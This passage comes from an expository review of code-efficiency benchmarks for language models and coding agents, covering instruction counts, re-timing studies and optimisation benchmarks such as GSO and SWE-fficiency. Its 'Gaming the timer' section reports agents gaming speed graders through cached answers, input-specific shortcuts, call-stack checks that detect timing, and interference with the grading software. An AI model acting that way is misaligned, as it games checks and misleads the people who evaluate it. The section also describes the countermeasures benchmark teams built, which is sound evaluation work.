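Instruction-tuned models usually wrote faster code than their base models. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, the instruction-tuned version's DPS was 19% higher on shared tasks. StarCoder2-15B was the exception. Instruction tuning was meant to produce correct and helpful answers, not fast code, so some good programming habits may improve both correctness and speed.

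Larger models did not reliably write more efficient code. The team compared 12 pairs of models, each pair from the same family, and the larger model did better in seven. In four pairs it did worse by more than 1%, and the largest drop was 6%. The team concludes that the usual gains from larger models don't clearly extend to efficiency. Twelve pairs from a few families can't rule out a modest benefit, but a benefit as strong as the one for correctness would probably have been visible.

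Asking for a fast implementation didn't consistently help either, and it often made the code less correct. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's DPS fell from 89.9 to 86.3 when the prompt asked for speed, and to 81.8 when it also asked the model to think step by step. GPT-4 Turbo's DPS rose from 88.5 to 90.5 and 91.5, respectively, with the same prompts. These averages cover slightly different sets of solved tasks, so small changes mean little. Still, EvalPlus leaves the request for speed out of its default prompt because it can harm weaker models, though it may help stronger ones.

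Results from October 2026 fit this pattern. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam asked four current models for efficient code, drew four programs per task and selected one by its test results and code quality. Compared with the same procedure without asking for efficiency, the normalised score rose by 2.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5. It fell by 11.9 points for Gemma 4 31B and by 2.3 and 2.6 points for the other two open models. The smaller changes may be due to chance.

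The same data raises doubts about how well EvalPerf tracks progress. In 2024, the instruction-trained version of Code Llama 7B had a normalised score of 77.3 and GPT-4 Turbo had 76.3. In Kadam's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78.1. The scores may be close because models still choose much the same algorithms for short tasks, despite having become far better at harder ones. The settings and the sets of tasks also differ, and Code Llama's average may cover mainly easier tasks, an advantage that EvalPerf's pairwise comparisons would remove. These figures alone don't show whether generated code has become more efficient since 2024.

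EvalPerf's scores varied very little between computers. Across two desktops, a workstation and a server, GPT-4's DPS ranged from 89.9 to 90.7, DeepSeek Coder 33B's from 85.4 to 85.6 and Code Llama 70B's from 78.8 to 79.4. The standard deviation was never more than 0.4% of the average. EffiBench's ratios, by contrast, changed with the version of Python.

EvalPerf's results are stable because it counts instructions and runs the reference programs on the same machine as the new ones, so a change that affects all programs equally cancels out. But all four computers had Intel or AMD processors with the same basic instruction set, so the test doesn't show whether the results would be as stable on phones or other machines with a different design.

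### COFFE's stricter comparison

*COFFE*, by Yun Peng and colleagues, also reuses existing correctness benchmarks and counts instructions. It has 398 function-level tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, and 358 tasks from contest-style datasets that ask for a complete program.

A language model creates the stress inputs by first writing contracts like those in EvalPlus, then writing short expressions or functions that generate large inputs. If several inputs break the same contract, a model is called again to determine whether the contract or the inputs are at fault. About 99% of the resulting tests ran without error on the canonical solutions, compared with 65% to 95% for simpler ways of prompting a model. The team generated 20 tests per task and kept the five that required the most instructions.

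Stress inputs revealed only moderately larger differences in efficiency between programs than the original tests did. When GPT-4o wrote 20 programs for each function-level task, their instruction counts varied by about 21% of the average on the original tests and 28% on the stress inputs.

COFFE's score, efficient@k, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts only correct programs that execute fewer instructions than the best canonical solution. On the function-level tasks, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 77.6% and an efficient@1 of 44.6%, from which the team concludes that nearly half of the correct programs were inefficient. That conclusion is too harsh, because a program that needs 0.1% more instructions than the canonical solution is counted as inefficient, just like one that needs a thousand times as many. If a model wrote essentially the same program as the canonical solution, tiny details could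 decide whether it counted as efficient.

Scores from the two halves of the benchmark are also not comparable, even though the formula is the same. Each function-level task has a single canonical solution, which its author didn't write for speed. Each contest task has about 67 human solutions, and a model must beat the best of them.

### Why instruction counts are steadier than seconds

Textbooks on computer design break a program's processor time into three factors:

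$$\text{CPU time} = \text{instructions} \times \text{cycles per instruction} \times \text{time per cycle}$$

A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. If the processor slows down to avoid overheating, each cycle takes longer. If another program pushes data out of the processor's fast local memory, some instructions need more cycles. Both lengthen the running time without changing how many instructions the program executes. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, switching between programs can add a few hundred instructions to the count, which is negligible for a stress test that executes billions.

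In two studies, instruction counts varied hundreds of times less between runs than elapsed time did. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites Yang and colleagues for run-to-run variation of 12% in elapsed time and 0.03% in instruction counts. In *COFFE*, repeated runs of the canonical solutions varied by 2.4% to 5.7% in time and by at most 0.005% in instruction counts. The figures for time differ because they depend on the machine and on how long the programs run.

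Timing noise can make a program seem faster when it isn't. Rua and colleagues recount that when the team behind PIE, an earlier benchmark, compared identical C++ programs on real hardware, they measured an average speed-up of 1.12 times. The team switched to a simulated processor, which gives the same result every time but is slow and awkward to use with Python. Modern processors count instructions in hardware with almost no overhead.

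ENAMEL measures elapsed time, and some of its tests must be very short. For example, a fast method needs only about 14 doubling steps to compute the 10,000th Fibonacci number, so the reference's running time and the time limit are both a tiny fraction of a second. Running each test six times reduces timing noise but can't remove it. Le and colleagues have since questioned whether the fast references in such benchmarks are measurably faster.

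### What instruction counts miss

The number of cycles per instruction depends on the program, largely because of how it uses memory, although COFFE treats the instruction count as the only one of the three factors that does. Suppose two C programs add up the numbers in a large table, one row by row and the other column by column. They execute almost the same instructions, so an instruction count would rate them as about equally efficient, but the column-by-column program can take several times as long. The computer stores each row in one continuous block, so the row-by-row program reads neighbouring numbers together, while the other keeps waiting for data from distant parts of memory.

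Instruction counts also miss the time saved by parallel work. If a program splits a calculation evenly between four processor cores, it may finish in little more than a quarter of the time, but the total number of instructions stays about the same, or rises slightly because the cores have to coordinate. Some processors also have instructions that add several pairs of numbers at once, so a program can execute fewer instructions without finishing proportionally sooner. Time spent waiting for a disk or a network barely affects the count.

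These problems are smaller for the tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, which call for short Python programs that run on one core and rarely use the disk. *COFFE* reports a correlation of 0.96 to 1.00 between instruction count and running time across canonical solutions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because HumanEval and MBPP have only one canonical solution per task, so the correlation there compares solutions to different tasks, some of which need far more work than others. It doesn't test whether instruction counts rank two solutions to the same task correctly, as an efficiency benchmark must.

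Rua and colleagues point out that instruction counts also don't measure a program's energy use or peak memory. A benchmark based on instructions would give the set-based version of triples_sum_to_zero full credit for its speed without penalizing its extra memory use.

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam compared published techniques for improving code and found that, in about half of the cases, efficiency techniques shortened running time without reducing instruction counts. Some of these gains may be timing noise, and others may be real improvements that instruction counts don't measure, such as better use of memory. Repeated timing on an otherwise idle machine could distinguish them.

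## Re-running the efficiency benchmarks: are the fast solutions faster?

In July 2026, Le and colleagues tested whether the fast references in EffiBench, Mercury, ENAMEL and EvalPerf really are faster. For each of 1,538 tasks, they timed the canonical solution against the program they took to be the benchmark's fast reference. The fast reference was significantly faster on only 94 tasks, or 6.11%.

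At face value, this means the four benchmarks can hardly ever detect an efficient program. But the study has weaknesses that affect some of the benchmarks much more than others.

### Thirty runs and 900 comparisons

Le and colleagues ran each program 30 times on a desktop computer, one task at a time and with nothing else running. They stopped any run that took longer than 300 seconds. By their count, EffiBench and Mercury had timed each program once, EvalPerf five times and ENAMEL six times. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on benchmarks built from real software projects.

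Le and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test to decide whether the fast reference was actually faster. The test compares every run of one program with every run of the other, which makes 900 pairs. If the two programs are equally fast, the reference should be faster in about 450 pairs. The result is significant at the usual 5% level if the reference is faster in at least about 562 pairs, which would happen less than 5% of the time if it had no real advantage. The test counts only which run in each pair was faster, so one extremely slow run has little effect on the result.

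They also calculated Cliff's delta, which is the share of pairs the reference wins minus the share it loses. It is 0 if wins and losses are equal and 1 if the reference wins every pair. They call a delta of at least 0.474 "large", which takes about 664 wins.

A small speed-up can produce a large delta. If one program takes 100 milliseconds on every run and another takes 101, the delta is 1, even though the difference is only 1%. On the tasks with significant results, the fast references were 6.6% to 27.1% faster on average.

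| Benchmark | Tasks | Fast reference significantly faster | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| ENAMEL | 164 | 11 | 6.7% |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 16 | 13.6% |
| Mercury | 256 | 11 | 4.3% |
| **Total** | **1,538** | **94** | **6.1%** |

Nearly all of the 94 successes probably reflect real differences. A 5% error rate over 1,538 tests could produce about 77 false alarms, but those are usually narrow wins. Of the 94 successes, 92 had a large delta, and luck alone would produce only one or two of those.

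### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equally fast"

The other 1,444 tasks are harder to interpret. The test was one-sided and checked only for the fast reference being faster, so a reference that took twice as long as the canonical solution counts as "not significant", just like one that took the same time. Le and colleagues also put a task in this group if the reference failed tests that the canonical solution passed, or if any run timed out.

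The results suggest that running times were not close on most of the 1,444 tasks. If they had been, about 70 of the references should have come out faster by chance, with a small or medium delta, but only two did. When Le and colleagues compared average running times across whole benchmarks, they also often found p-values close to 1, which in a one-sided test mean that the reference tended to be slower.

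Some of the reference solutions may really be slower on the inputs used. For example, the set-based version of triples_sum_to_zero may be slower on a list of six numbers.

Even when two programs run at nearly the same speed, a non-significant result may only mean there were too few runs. Suppose a program's running time typically varies by 5% from run to run, and the fast reference is 1% faster. With 30 runs of each, the test would detect the difference only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need more than 300 runs of each.

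Larger inputs are often a better remedy than more runs because they widen the difference between two programs. If a larger input widened it to 10%, five runs of each program would usually be enough. Longer runs also tend to be steadier. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* timed its sample programs five times each on an otherwise idle desktop and found that the shortest ones varied most relative to their running time.

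Le and colleagues couldn't confirm an advantage on 1,444 tasks, which is weaker than finding that no advantage exists. To show that two programs are equally fast, they would have had to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 5%, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

### What the fast references changed

To find out why so few references won, two of the researchers compared the programs by hand for 308 of the 1,444 tasks. They first classified each pair separately and agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement). The process took about 1,200 hours of work.

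Le and colleagues found no meaningful change in performance in 99 of the 308 pairs. The two programs were identical in 15 of these pairs and differed only in details such as variable names or the order of conditions in 80. In the other four, a built-in function replaced equivalent hand-written code. In one Mercury task, the supposedly faster program only rearranges some "if" statements. They ran each program 30 times and found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.18).

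The other 209 pairs contained a change that could plausibly affect speed. In 183, the two programs used different algorithms, and in 26 they used different data structures, such as a set instead of a list. Le and colleagues conclude that these improvements are real but the test inputs are too small to show them. In EffiBench's task 3, which is to find the longest stretch of a string without a repeated character, the longest test string has ten characters.

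They then had two language models classify the remaining 1,136 pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 found potentially important changes in 76% of them and GPT-4o in 74%, although both models agreed less closely with the researchers than the researchers did with each other (kappas of 0.72 and 0.75).

However, the classification doesn't show that the change made the program faster. A pair qualified if the two programs used substantially different algorithms, and a different algorithm can be slower. Running the programs on larger inputs is a more direct test.

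### Larger inputs, clearer differences

Le and colleagues generated stress inputs with a system of three language-model agents. The first agent reads the task and a program, then writes tests intended to make inefficient code run longer. If a test fails on the canonical solution, a second agent works out why, and a third repairs the test. The system tries to produce ten tests per task, in two batches of five, and discards any that still fail after several rounds of repairs. For EffiBench's task 3, it produced strings of a million characters.

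The team used these inputs on 1,345 tasks, leaving out the 99 with no meaningful change. The table shows how many fast references were now significantly faster. The totals combine the hand-checked tasks with the rest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | With DeepSeek-V3.1's inputs | With GPT-4o's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 882 | 159 (18%) | 178 (20%) |
| ENAMEL | 138 | 86 (62%) | 82 (59%) |
| EvalPerf | 97 | 37 (38%) | 38 (39%) |
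| Mercury | 228 | 41 (18%) | 44 (19%) |
| **Total** | **1,345** | **323 (24%)** | **342 (25%)** |

All of these differences had a large delta. With the same two language models, COFFE's method of generating inputs revealed differences on only 27 and 6 tasks. A weak result was expected, because COFFE's own inputs had increased the variation between programs only moderately, but the gap is surprisingly wide.

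The results confirm that small inputs had hidden many real improvements, but they don't show that the other 75% of tasks have no improvement, because on some tasks the agents wrote inputs for the wrong function. For one task, they tested a helper function that exists in the canonical solution but not in the fast reference, so the two couldn't be compared.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same inputs

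Le and colleagues also had three models solve all 1,538 tasks and compared their programs with the canonical solutions. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model's program was significantly faster.

| Model | Original tests | DeepSeek-V3.1's inputs | GPT-4o's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.2% | 25.7% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | 17.8% | 17.0% |

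For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that Anthropic has since replaced, the number of tasks on which its code was faster rose from 150 to 680 or 698, depending on the inputs, although the code itself had not changed. The gap between the best and worst of the three models also grew, from less than 5 points to more than 26. The original tests did not show most of the cases in which Claude's code was faster, or much of the difference between the models.

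The larger figures have their own bias. The agent that wrote the stress inputs could see the code it was trying to slow down, apparently the canonical solution, so its inputs target the weak points of the human program and may miss those of Claude's. Le and colleagues report how often a model's program was faster, but not how often it was slower. If Claude's code was slower on many of the other tasks, the 45% figure could make its overall record look much better than it is.

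The percentages also depend on correctness, so they don't rank the models by efficiency. An incorrect program counts as not faster, so a model that solves fewer tasks gets a lower percentage even if its correct programs are just as fast. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Flash comes below GPT-4o mini. Le and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it reasons at greater length, but they didn't test this explanation.

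### A comparison that runs backwards

The study's most serious problem concerns EffiBench, which supplies 1,000 of the 1,538 tasks. Le and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs as the fast references for these tasks. But EffiBench measures efficiency against human-written canonical solutions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is one of the models under test. Huang and colleagues reported that its correct programs took 3.18 to 3.40 times as long as the canonical solutions, depending on the model's version. So for nearly two-thirds of the tasks, Le and colleagues were testing whether the program rated slower in EffiBench was the faster one.

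GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed more than half of the problems, with a pass@1 on EffiBench between 42.3% and 49.3%. If Le and colleagues used its programs unchanged, at least about 500 would have failed the correctness check and counted as "not significant" whatever their speed. That would help explain why so few of the comparisons were close.

Without EffiBench, 38 of the remaining 538 references (7.1%) were significantly faster, so the headline figure hardly changes. But that is only about a third of the evidence, and two of the three other benchmarks raise a different question.

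### Which inputs did the team run?

Le and colleagues found the inputs in ENAMEL and EvalPerf too small, which is odd because both benchmarks come with stress inputs. Their main example from ENAMEL is triples_sum_to_zero, for which they report that the longest list has six numbers. This is true of HumanEval's original tests, but Qiu and colleagues built ENAMEL to replace those tests with larger ones. They also list this task among the hard problems for which their reference solution is much more efficient.

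The number of tasks also points to HumanEval. Le and colleagues count 164 ENAMEL tasks, the size of the full HumanEval, but Qiu and colleagues kept only 142. PyPI's *ENAMEL* page, which distributes the benchmark's software, also gives 142. It directs users to download the generated tests separately, so a team could easily have ended up with ENAMEL's solutions but not its inputs. The extra 22 tasks matter little by themselves, because even if none of them produced a significant result, removing them would raise ENAMEL's share only from 6.7% to 7.7%.

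ENAMEL reports that 34 of HumanEval's canonical solutions exceeded the time limit on its own tests, where the limit is twice the fast reference's longest running time. Thirty runs should easily be enough to detect a difference that large, yet Le and colleagues found significant differences on only 11 tasks. A few of the 34 may have hit the 300-second limit and been counted as "not significant", but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The most likely explanation is that Le and colleagues ran HumanEval's small correctness tests.

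The evidence on EvalPerf is less clear. Le and colleagues count 118 tasks, which matches the current version, and attribute EvalPerf's higher success rate to its computationally demanding inputs. But they say the tests for one task, which counts how often each item occurs in a nested list, contain only small lists, even though EvalPlus supplies a stress input for every task. The 16 significant results are closer to what correctness tests would produce, since the EvalPerf team found that such tests separated correct programs into at least four levels of efficiency on only 25 tasks.

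It is also unclear which programs Le and colleagues used as EvalPerf's fast references. They call these references human-optimised, but language models wrote EvalPerf's reference programs, and each task has several, ranging from slow to fast. The canonical solution may already be as fast as the best of them, in which case none would beat it by much.

The paper doesn't identify the test files or reference programs precisely enough to settle these questions, so its results can't show that ENAMEL or EvalPerf fails when used as its designers intended. The results even offer some support for ENAMEL, because about 60% of its re-tested references were significantly faster than the canonical solutions on large inputs, a much higher share than for any other benchmark.

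The criticism of small inputs applies better to EffiBench and Mercury, because language models wrote their test generators. Qiu and colleagues had already found that these tests are mostly random. Random inputs can fail to expose slow methods, as they did on HumanEval's prime-number task.

Mercury offers the fairest comparison of the four, since both programs in each pair come from human submissions. Only 11 of its 256 fast references were significantly faster than the canonical solution, and even with stress inputs, fewer than a fifth of those re-tested were. But Mercury's score depends on the range between the fastest and slowest human solutions, while Le and colleagues compared the fast solution with a single canonical one. The full range may be wide enough to measure even where the difference between those two solutions is too small.

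### Do models write slow code?

The results from Le and colleagues don't overturn earlier studies' conclusion that models write slower code than people. Small inputs usually hide differences in speed, so they wouldn't by themselves make GPT-4's code look three times as slow as a human's. Random timing noise wouldn't either, because it mostly cancels out when researchers average over hundreds of programs. If the gap between two models is large, a benchmark can rank them correctly even if it can't show which program is faster on any single task.

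Small gaps are less reliable. For example, StarCoder2-15B's lead of less than a point over DeepSeek Coder 33B on Mercury is based on single runs and on reference times that may partly reflect noise. Le and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Islam and colleagues of 298 LeetCode tasks that all 20 models had solved. The human solutions took 74.16 milliseconds on average, while the models' averages ranged from 75.64 for DeepSeek-V3 to 147.95 for GPT-4 Turbo. If the inputs were small, DeepSeek-V3's near tie with the human programmers doesn't show that it chose equally good algorithms. Noise doesn't explain why GPT-4 Turbo's average is about twice the human one.

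The new timings cast some doubt on EffiBench's figures. Huang and colleagues found that none of GPT-4's roughly 500 correct programs was faster than the human solution. When Le and colleagues timed programs from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, 56 were significantly faster, as were 53 from GPT-4o mini. This adds to the suspicion that a fixed delay slowed the generated programs in the original measurements.

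With GPT-4o's stress inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs beat the human solution on 454 of EffiBench's 1,000 tasks. These inputs favour the model, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a general rule that models write slower code than people. To find out which is faster overall, researchers would need inputs that target the weak points of both programs, and would have to count losses as well as wins.

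## Optimising real software: GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency

EffiBench, Mercury, ENAMEL and EvalPerf time short programs that a model writes from scratch. Developers more often want to speed up a large program that already works. GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, all from 2025, test this ability in agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands. The agent receives a complete codebase and must submit a patch that makes part of it faster without breaking anything.

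In an optimisation task, the tests already pass and only check that the agent hasn't changed what the program does, whereas in a bug-fixing benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, some tests fail at first and the agent has to make them pass. The agent also has to find the code that takes the most time, which is usually obvious in a ten-line function.

### Tasks, workloads and scores

All three benchmarks take their tasks from changes that developers made to open-source projects, mainly Python libraries for science and data analysis. The developer's change, known as the expert patch, shows that a speed-up is possible and serves as a reference to compare the agent's patch with.

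| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 from 10 projects | 140 from 9 projects | 498 from 9 projects |
| Workload to time | Tests written by a language model | The project's own unit tests | Scripts written by the research team |
| Correctness check | Output matches a stored reference | The timed unit tests still pass | Unit tests that exercise the code the expert changed still pass |
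| What the agent sees | A performance test | The functions to speed up | The workload script |
| Score | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed | Average reduction in running time | Average speed-up relative to the expert's |

To build *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find changes that looked like optimisations and write performance tests for them. They ran the tests before and after each change, kept the clear improvements and reviewed those by hand. About 60% of the tasks need edits in languages other than Python, such as C. The median expert patch changes 108 lines, compared with six in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the output checks may be weak. One test in the paper replaces words in thousands of lines of text but checks only the size of the result and the first five lines, so a patch that garbled the rest would pass.

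*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with 102,241 pull requests, or proposed changes, and timed each project's unit tests before and after the change. To keep the score deliberately cautious, the grader runs each test 20 times on the old code and 20 times on the new, and drops outliers. It then shortens the old times by 1%, 2% and so on, checking at each step whether the new code is still significantly faster. The last percentage that passes is the gain. If a test took 100 milliseconds before the patch and 85 after, the gain would be about 14% with very little noise, and smaller with more noise.

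To build *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) searched 96,457 pull requests for words such as "speedup" and dropped any that changed the project's tests, since those usually add new behaviour. SWE-bench required new tests, so the two benchmarks have no tasks in common. Two of the researchers then spent about 200 hours writing workload scripts for 1,041 candidates, using the original developer's timing script where they could. They kept the 498 tasks on which the expert patch cut the running time by more than twice its standard deviation. The median task has 7,723 unit tests to check that the code still works.

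Writing the workloads by hand seems to have been worthwhile. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them instead, 47% showed no significant gain from the expert patch. A stronger model might do better, especially if it could also read the developers' discussion of the change.

### A rotation in Matplotlib

One SWE-fficiency task comes from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Matplotlib stores the position and orientation of a shape as a 3×3 table of numbers, and a function called rotate updates the table. The core of the original code, slightly simplified, builds a second table for the rotation and has the NumPy library multiply the two:

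```python
c, s = math.cos(theta), math.sin(theta)
rotation = np.array([[c, -s, 0], [s, c, 0], [0, 0, 1]])
self._mtx = np.dot(rotation, self._mtx)
```

NumPy is very fast on large tables, but every call has a fixed cost, and with only nine numbers that cost outweighs the arithmetic. The expert took the numbers out of the table and did the sums directly, for the two rows that a rotation changes:

```python
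c, s = math.cos(theta), math.sin(theta)
m = self._mtx
(p, q, r), (t, u, v), _ = m.tolist()
m[0, 0], m[0, 1], m[0, 2] = c*p - s*t, c*q - s*u, c*r - s*v
m[1, 0], m[1, 1], m[1, 2] = s*p + c*t, s*q + c*u, s*r + c*v
```

This made the workload 1.9 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the original multiplication but saved the most recent rotation table to reuse if the next call had the same angle. Its version was 2.4 times as fast as the original code, which beat the expert's. But the saved table wouldn't help a program that rotates each shape by a different angle, whereas the expert's change helps with every angle.

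SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's, which gives 1.29 for this task. The same model scored only 0.11 on a task from pandas, a data-analysis library. The expert made the workload 20.5 times as fast by avoiding a slow conversion altogether. The model avoided the conversion only for data with no missing values, and made the workload only 2.3 times as fast.

The benchmark combines the ratios r₁ to r_N of all N tasks with a harmonic mean:

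$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1/r_i}$$

For the two tasks above, the ordinary average would be 0.70, but the harmonic mean is 0.21 because it gives much more weight to low ratios. If a patch fails the unit tests, the grader scores the code as if it were unchanged. The ratio is then 0.5 if the expert doubled the speed, and 0.001, the lowest value allowed, if the expert made the code at least a thousand times faster.

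### From under 5% to 41% on GSO

When Shetty and colleagues first tested models on GSO in 2025, every model succeeded on less than 5% of tasks with one attempt, and GPT-4o succeeded on none. The two models they also tested with ten attempts reached about 15%. One of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 21% of the Python-only tasks this way but 4% of the others.

On SWE-Perf, the expert patches cut running time by 10.85% on average, and the best agent cut it by 2.26%. On SWE-fficiency, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved 0.225 times the expert speed-up, and the mean of the 15 models was about 0.09. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.039, although it solved 62.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Ma and colleagues describe "less than 0.23 times" the expert speed-up as the average across agents, but that figure is close to the best score.

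GSO scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter update (GSO, 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.2% by April 30, 2026, when Chen and colleagues (not the HumanEval team) collected the public results.

The other two benchmarks have fewer new results. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page lists a score of 0.348 that the Chinese company MiniMax reported for its M3 model. LLM Stats' *SWE-Perf* page lists 0.031, or 3.1%, for the company's earlier M2.1. Both pages date from June 2026, so they don't cover models released in the second half of the year. *Beyond Passing Tests* counts GSO and SWE-fficiency among the benchmarks that dominate model releases in 2026, which suggests that companies pay some attention to optimisation.

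### How much room is left

Agents still seem far behind the experts when judged by the score of 0.23, but these figures from Chen and colleagues show that the same patches look very different when counted in other ways.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency score | Median ratio to expert | Tasks where it beat the expert | Score with lowest ratio set at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.01 | 52% | 0.95 |
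| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.00 | 52% | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.99 | 43% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.99 | 47% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.95 | 46% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.50 | 8% | 0.61 |

On a typical SWE-fficiency task, the best of these models matched the expert, but a few very low ratios pulled the scores down. Claude Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task, and without that task its score would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.225. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the lowest possible ratio on the last one would score 0.33. Across the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues compared, the worst ten tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in the score.

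A ratio near the minimum can simply mean that the agent missed an enormous speed-up and left the program as it was. Such a heavy penalty might make sense if agents were instead making programs a thousand times slower. When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.5 to reduce the effect of any one bad task, six of the eight models changed rank. The official rankings also differ between benchmarks, with GPT-5 second of the eight on SWE-fficiency but seventh on GSO.

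Ma and colleagues chose this score over a simple pass rate because it can keep rising after agents outperform the experts. For now, an agent raises its score far more by avoiding a few very bad results than by beating the expert on hundreds of tasks.

Chen and colleagues also pooled ten public submissions to see which of 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks with reliable expert patches no agent had solved. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks, and on 449 at least one correct patch was faster than the original code. On the other 66 tasks, where no submission matched the expert, the best patch typically reached 85% to 88% of expert speed. Ten submissions together naturally do better than one, and individual agents still have plenty of room to improve, since the best single submission on GSO missed the target on 59% of tasks.

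The expert patches are public, so models may have trained on them. Shetty and colleagues argued in 2025 that scores were too low for contamination to be a concern, but that argument is much weaker with a score of 41%. They also point out that an agent can't beat the expert's patch just by copying it. In one GSO task, o4-mini rewrote how the Pillow library reads image files so that the work grew linearly with the number of frames instead of quadratically, while the human developer had only added a simple check.

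When agents fall short, they often work on the wrong parts of the code or stop too soon. Ma and colleagues analysed five agent set-ups from 2025 and found that roughly 70% of the experts' gains came from functions the agent had not improved. Agents whose code was slower than the expert's typically stopped after 30 to 50 actions, although they were allowed 100. On GSO, three-quarters of attempts ended before 100 steps even when the limit was 200 or more.

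### Replaying the expert patches on other machines

Speed depends on hardware, so an expert patch that helps on one computer may do little on another. Chen and colleagues ran all 740 expert patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, two Intel and two AMD, released between 2019 and 2025. They then applied the rule that each benchmark had used to accept its tasks. GSO requires each test to run at least 1.2 times as fast (1.1 for some tasks with few tests), SWE-Perf requires a gain above 5%, and SWE-fficiency requires the runtime to fall by more than twice the standard deviation.

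| Benchmark | Expert patches | Faster than the original in every replay | Met the benchmark's rule in every replay | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

The replays undermine SWE-Perf, because the expert patches made almost no difference to its tests' running times. Noisy machines don't explain this, since those times varied less between replays than the other two benchmarks' did. Developers write unit tests to check behaviour quickly, and SWE-Perf's took 0.28 seconds on average, so many of them probably never put enough load on the improved code. Le and colleagues found the same weakness in benchmarks of short functions. SWE-Perf had included only gains above 5%, so some of the original gains may have depended on conditions on the machines used to measure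 them. Because the expert patches now make so little measurable difference, the rise from 2.26% to 3.1% since 2025 is not good evidence of progress.

The figure for GSO looks worse than it is. If the replays were independent, a task with a 95% chance of meeting the rule in each one would pass all twelve only about 54% of the time. Most of GSO's expert patches were still faster than the original code in every replay, and the typical patch more than halved the running time. The benchmark also runs the expert's version and the agent's on the same machine, so when the expert's gain is smaller, the agent's target is lower too. Separately, four GSO tasks and two SWE-Perf tasks failed to run properly in at least one replay, for reasons such as missing data or software.

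SWE-fficiency did best, with 83% of its tasks meeting the rule every time. Ma and colleagues report that its scores vary by less than 0.5% when they time the same patches again on the same type of machine. A second attempt by the same agent could still score differently. In this timing check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.048, twice the 0.024 in the main results, perhaps because the patches came from a different run.

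### Gaming the timer

An agent can raise a speed score without making the software more useful. While building GSO, Shetty and colleagues noticed that some tests revealed the grader would call a function repeatedly with the same inputs, so models saved the first answer and returned it every time. The team removed these hints, moved the repetition outside the test script, and dropped tasks on which this kind of caching was enough to match the expert.

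Other patches worked only for the inputs in the test. For example, o4-mini replaced a pandas date-formatting function with one that had a shortcut for monthly dates in the default format. GSO instructs agents not to tailor their changes to the example, and the grader runs additional tests with different inputs to catch agents that do.

As models improved, these measures were not enough. According to GSO's leaderboard notes, top models also save results deceptively or interfere with the grading software. In response, the team released HackDetector on November 3, 2025, according to GSO's project page. It compares an agent's patch with the expert's and with the tests, and the leaderboard now has a second column of scores with penalties for the cheating it detects.

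Ma and colleagues found that some agents wrote patches that ran faster only when the benchmark was timing them. These patches detected the timing by inspecting Python's call stack, the list of functions currently running, to see which function had called them. The grader now fails any patch that adds code to inspect the stack, which it checks by scanning the added lines. One expert patch would break this rule for a legitimate reason, because it speeds up a pandas function that inspects the stack.

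Other agents saved results from one timing run and reused them in the next, so the grader now starts each run in a separate process to prevent this. That mostly solves the problem, but in the example that Ma and colleagues publish, each process still calls the workload five times before reporting a time. A patch that saved the first answer could skip the work in the other four calls and appear up to five times as fast.

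Changes that help only some inputs are the hardest to judge, because experts make them too. Ma and colleagues cite a change to NumPy that sped up small arrays and slowed down large ones, which the maintainers accepted because small arrays were a common bottleneck. SWE-fficiency therefore allows patches tuned to the size or type of the data. Claude's saved rotation table could be a sensible improvement if real programs often repeat an angle, but a single workload can't show whether they do.

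SWE-Perf hides the tests from the agent and tells it only which functions to improve. He et al. feared that an agent that could see the tests would remove every feature the tests didn't use. Hiding them makes that harder, but it also hides the workload, which a developer would normally include when reporting slow software.

### Speed on request

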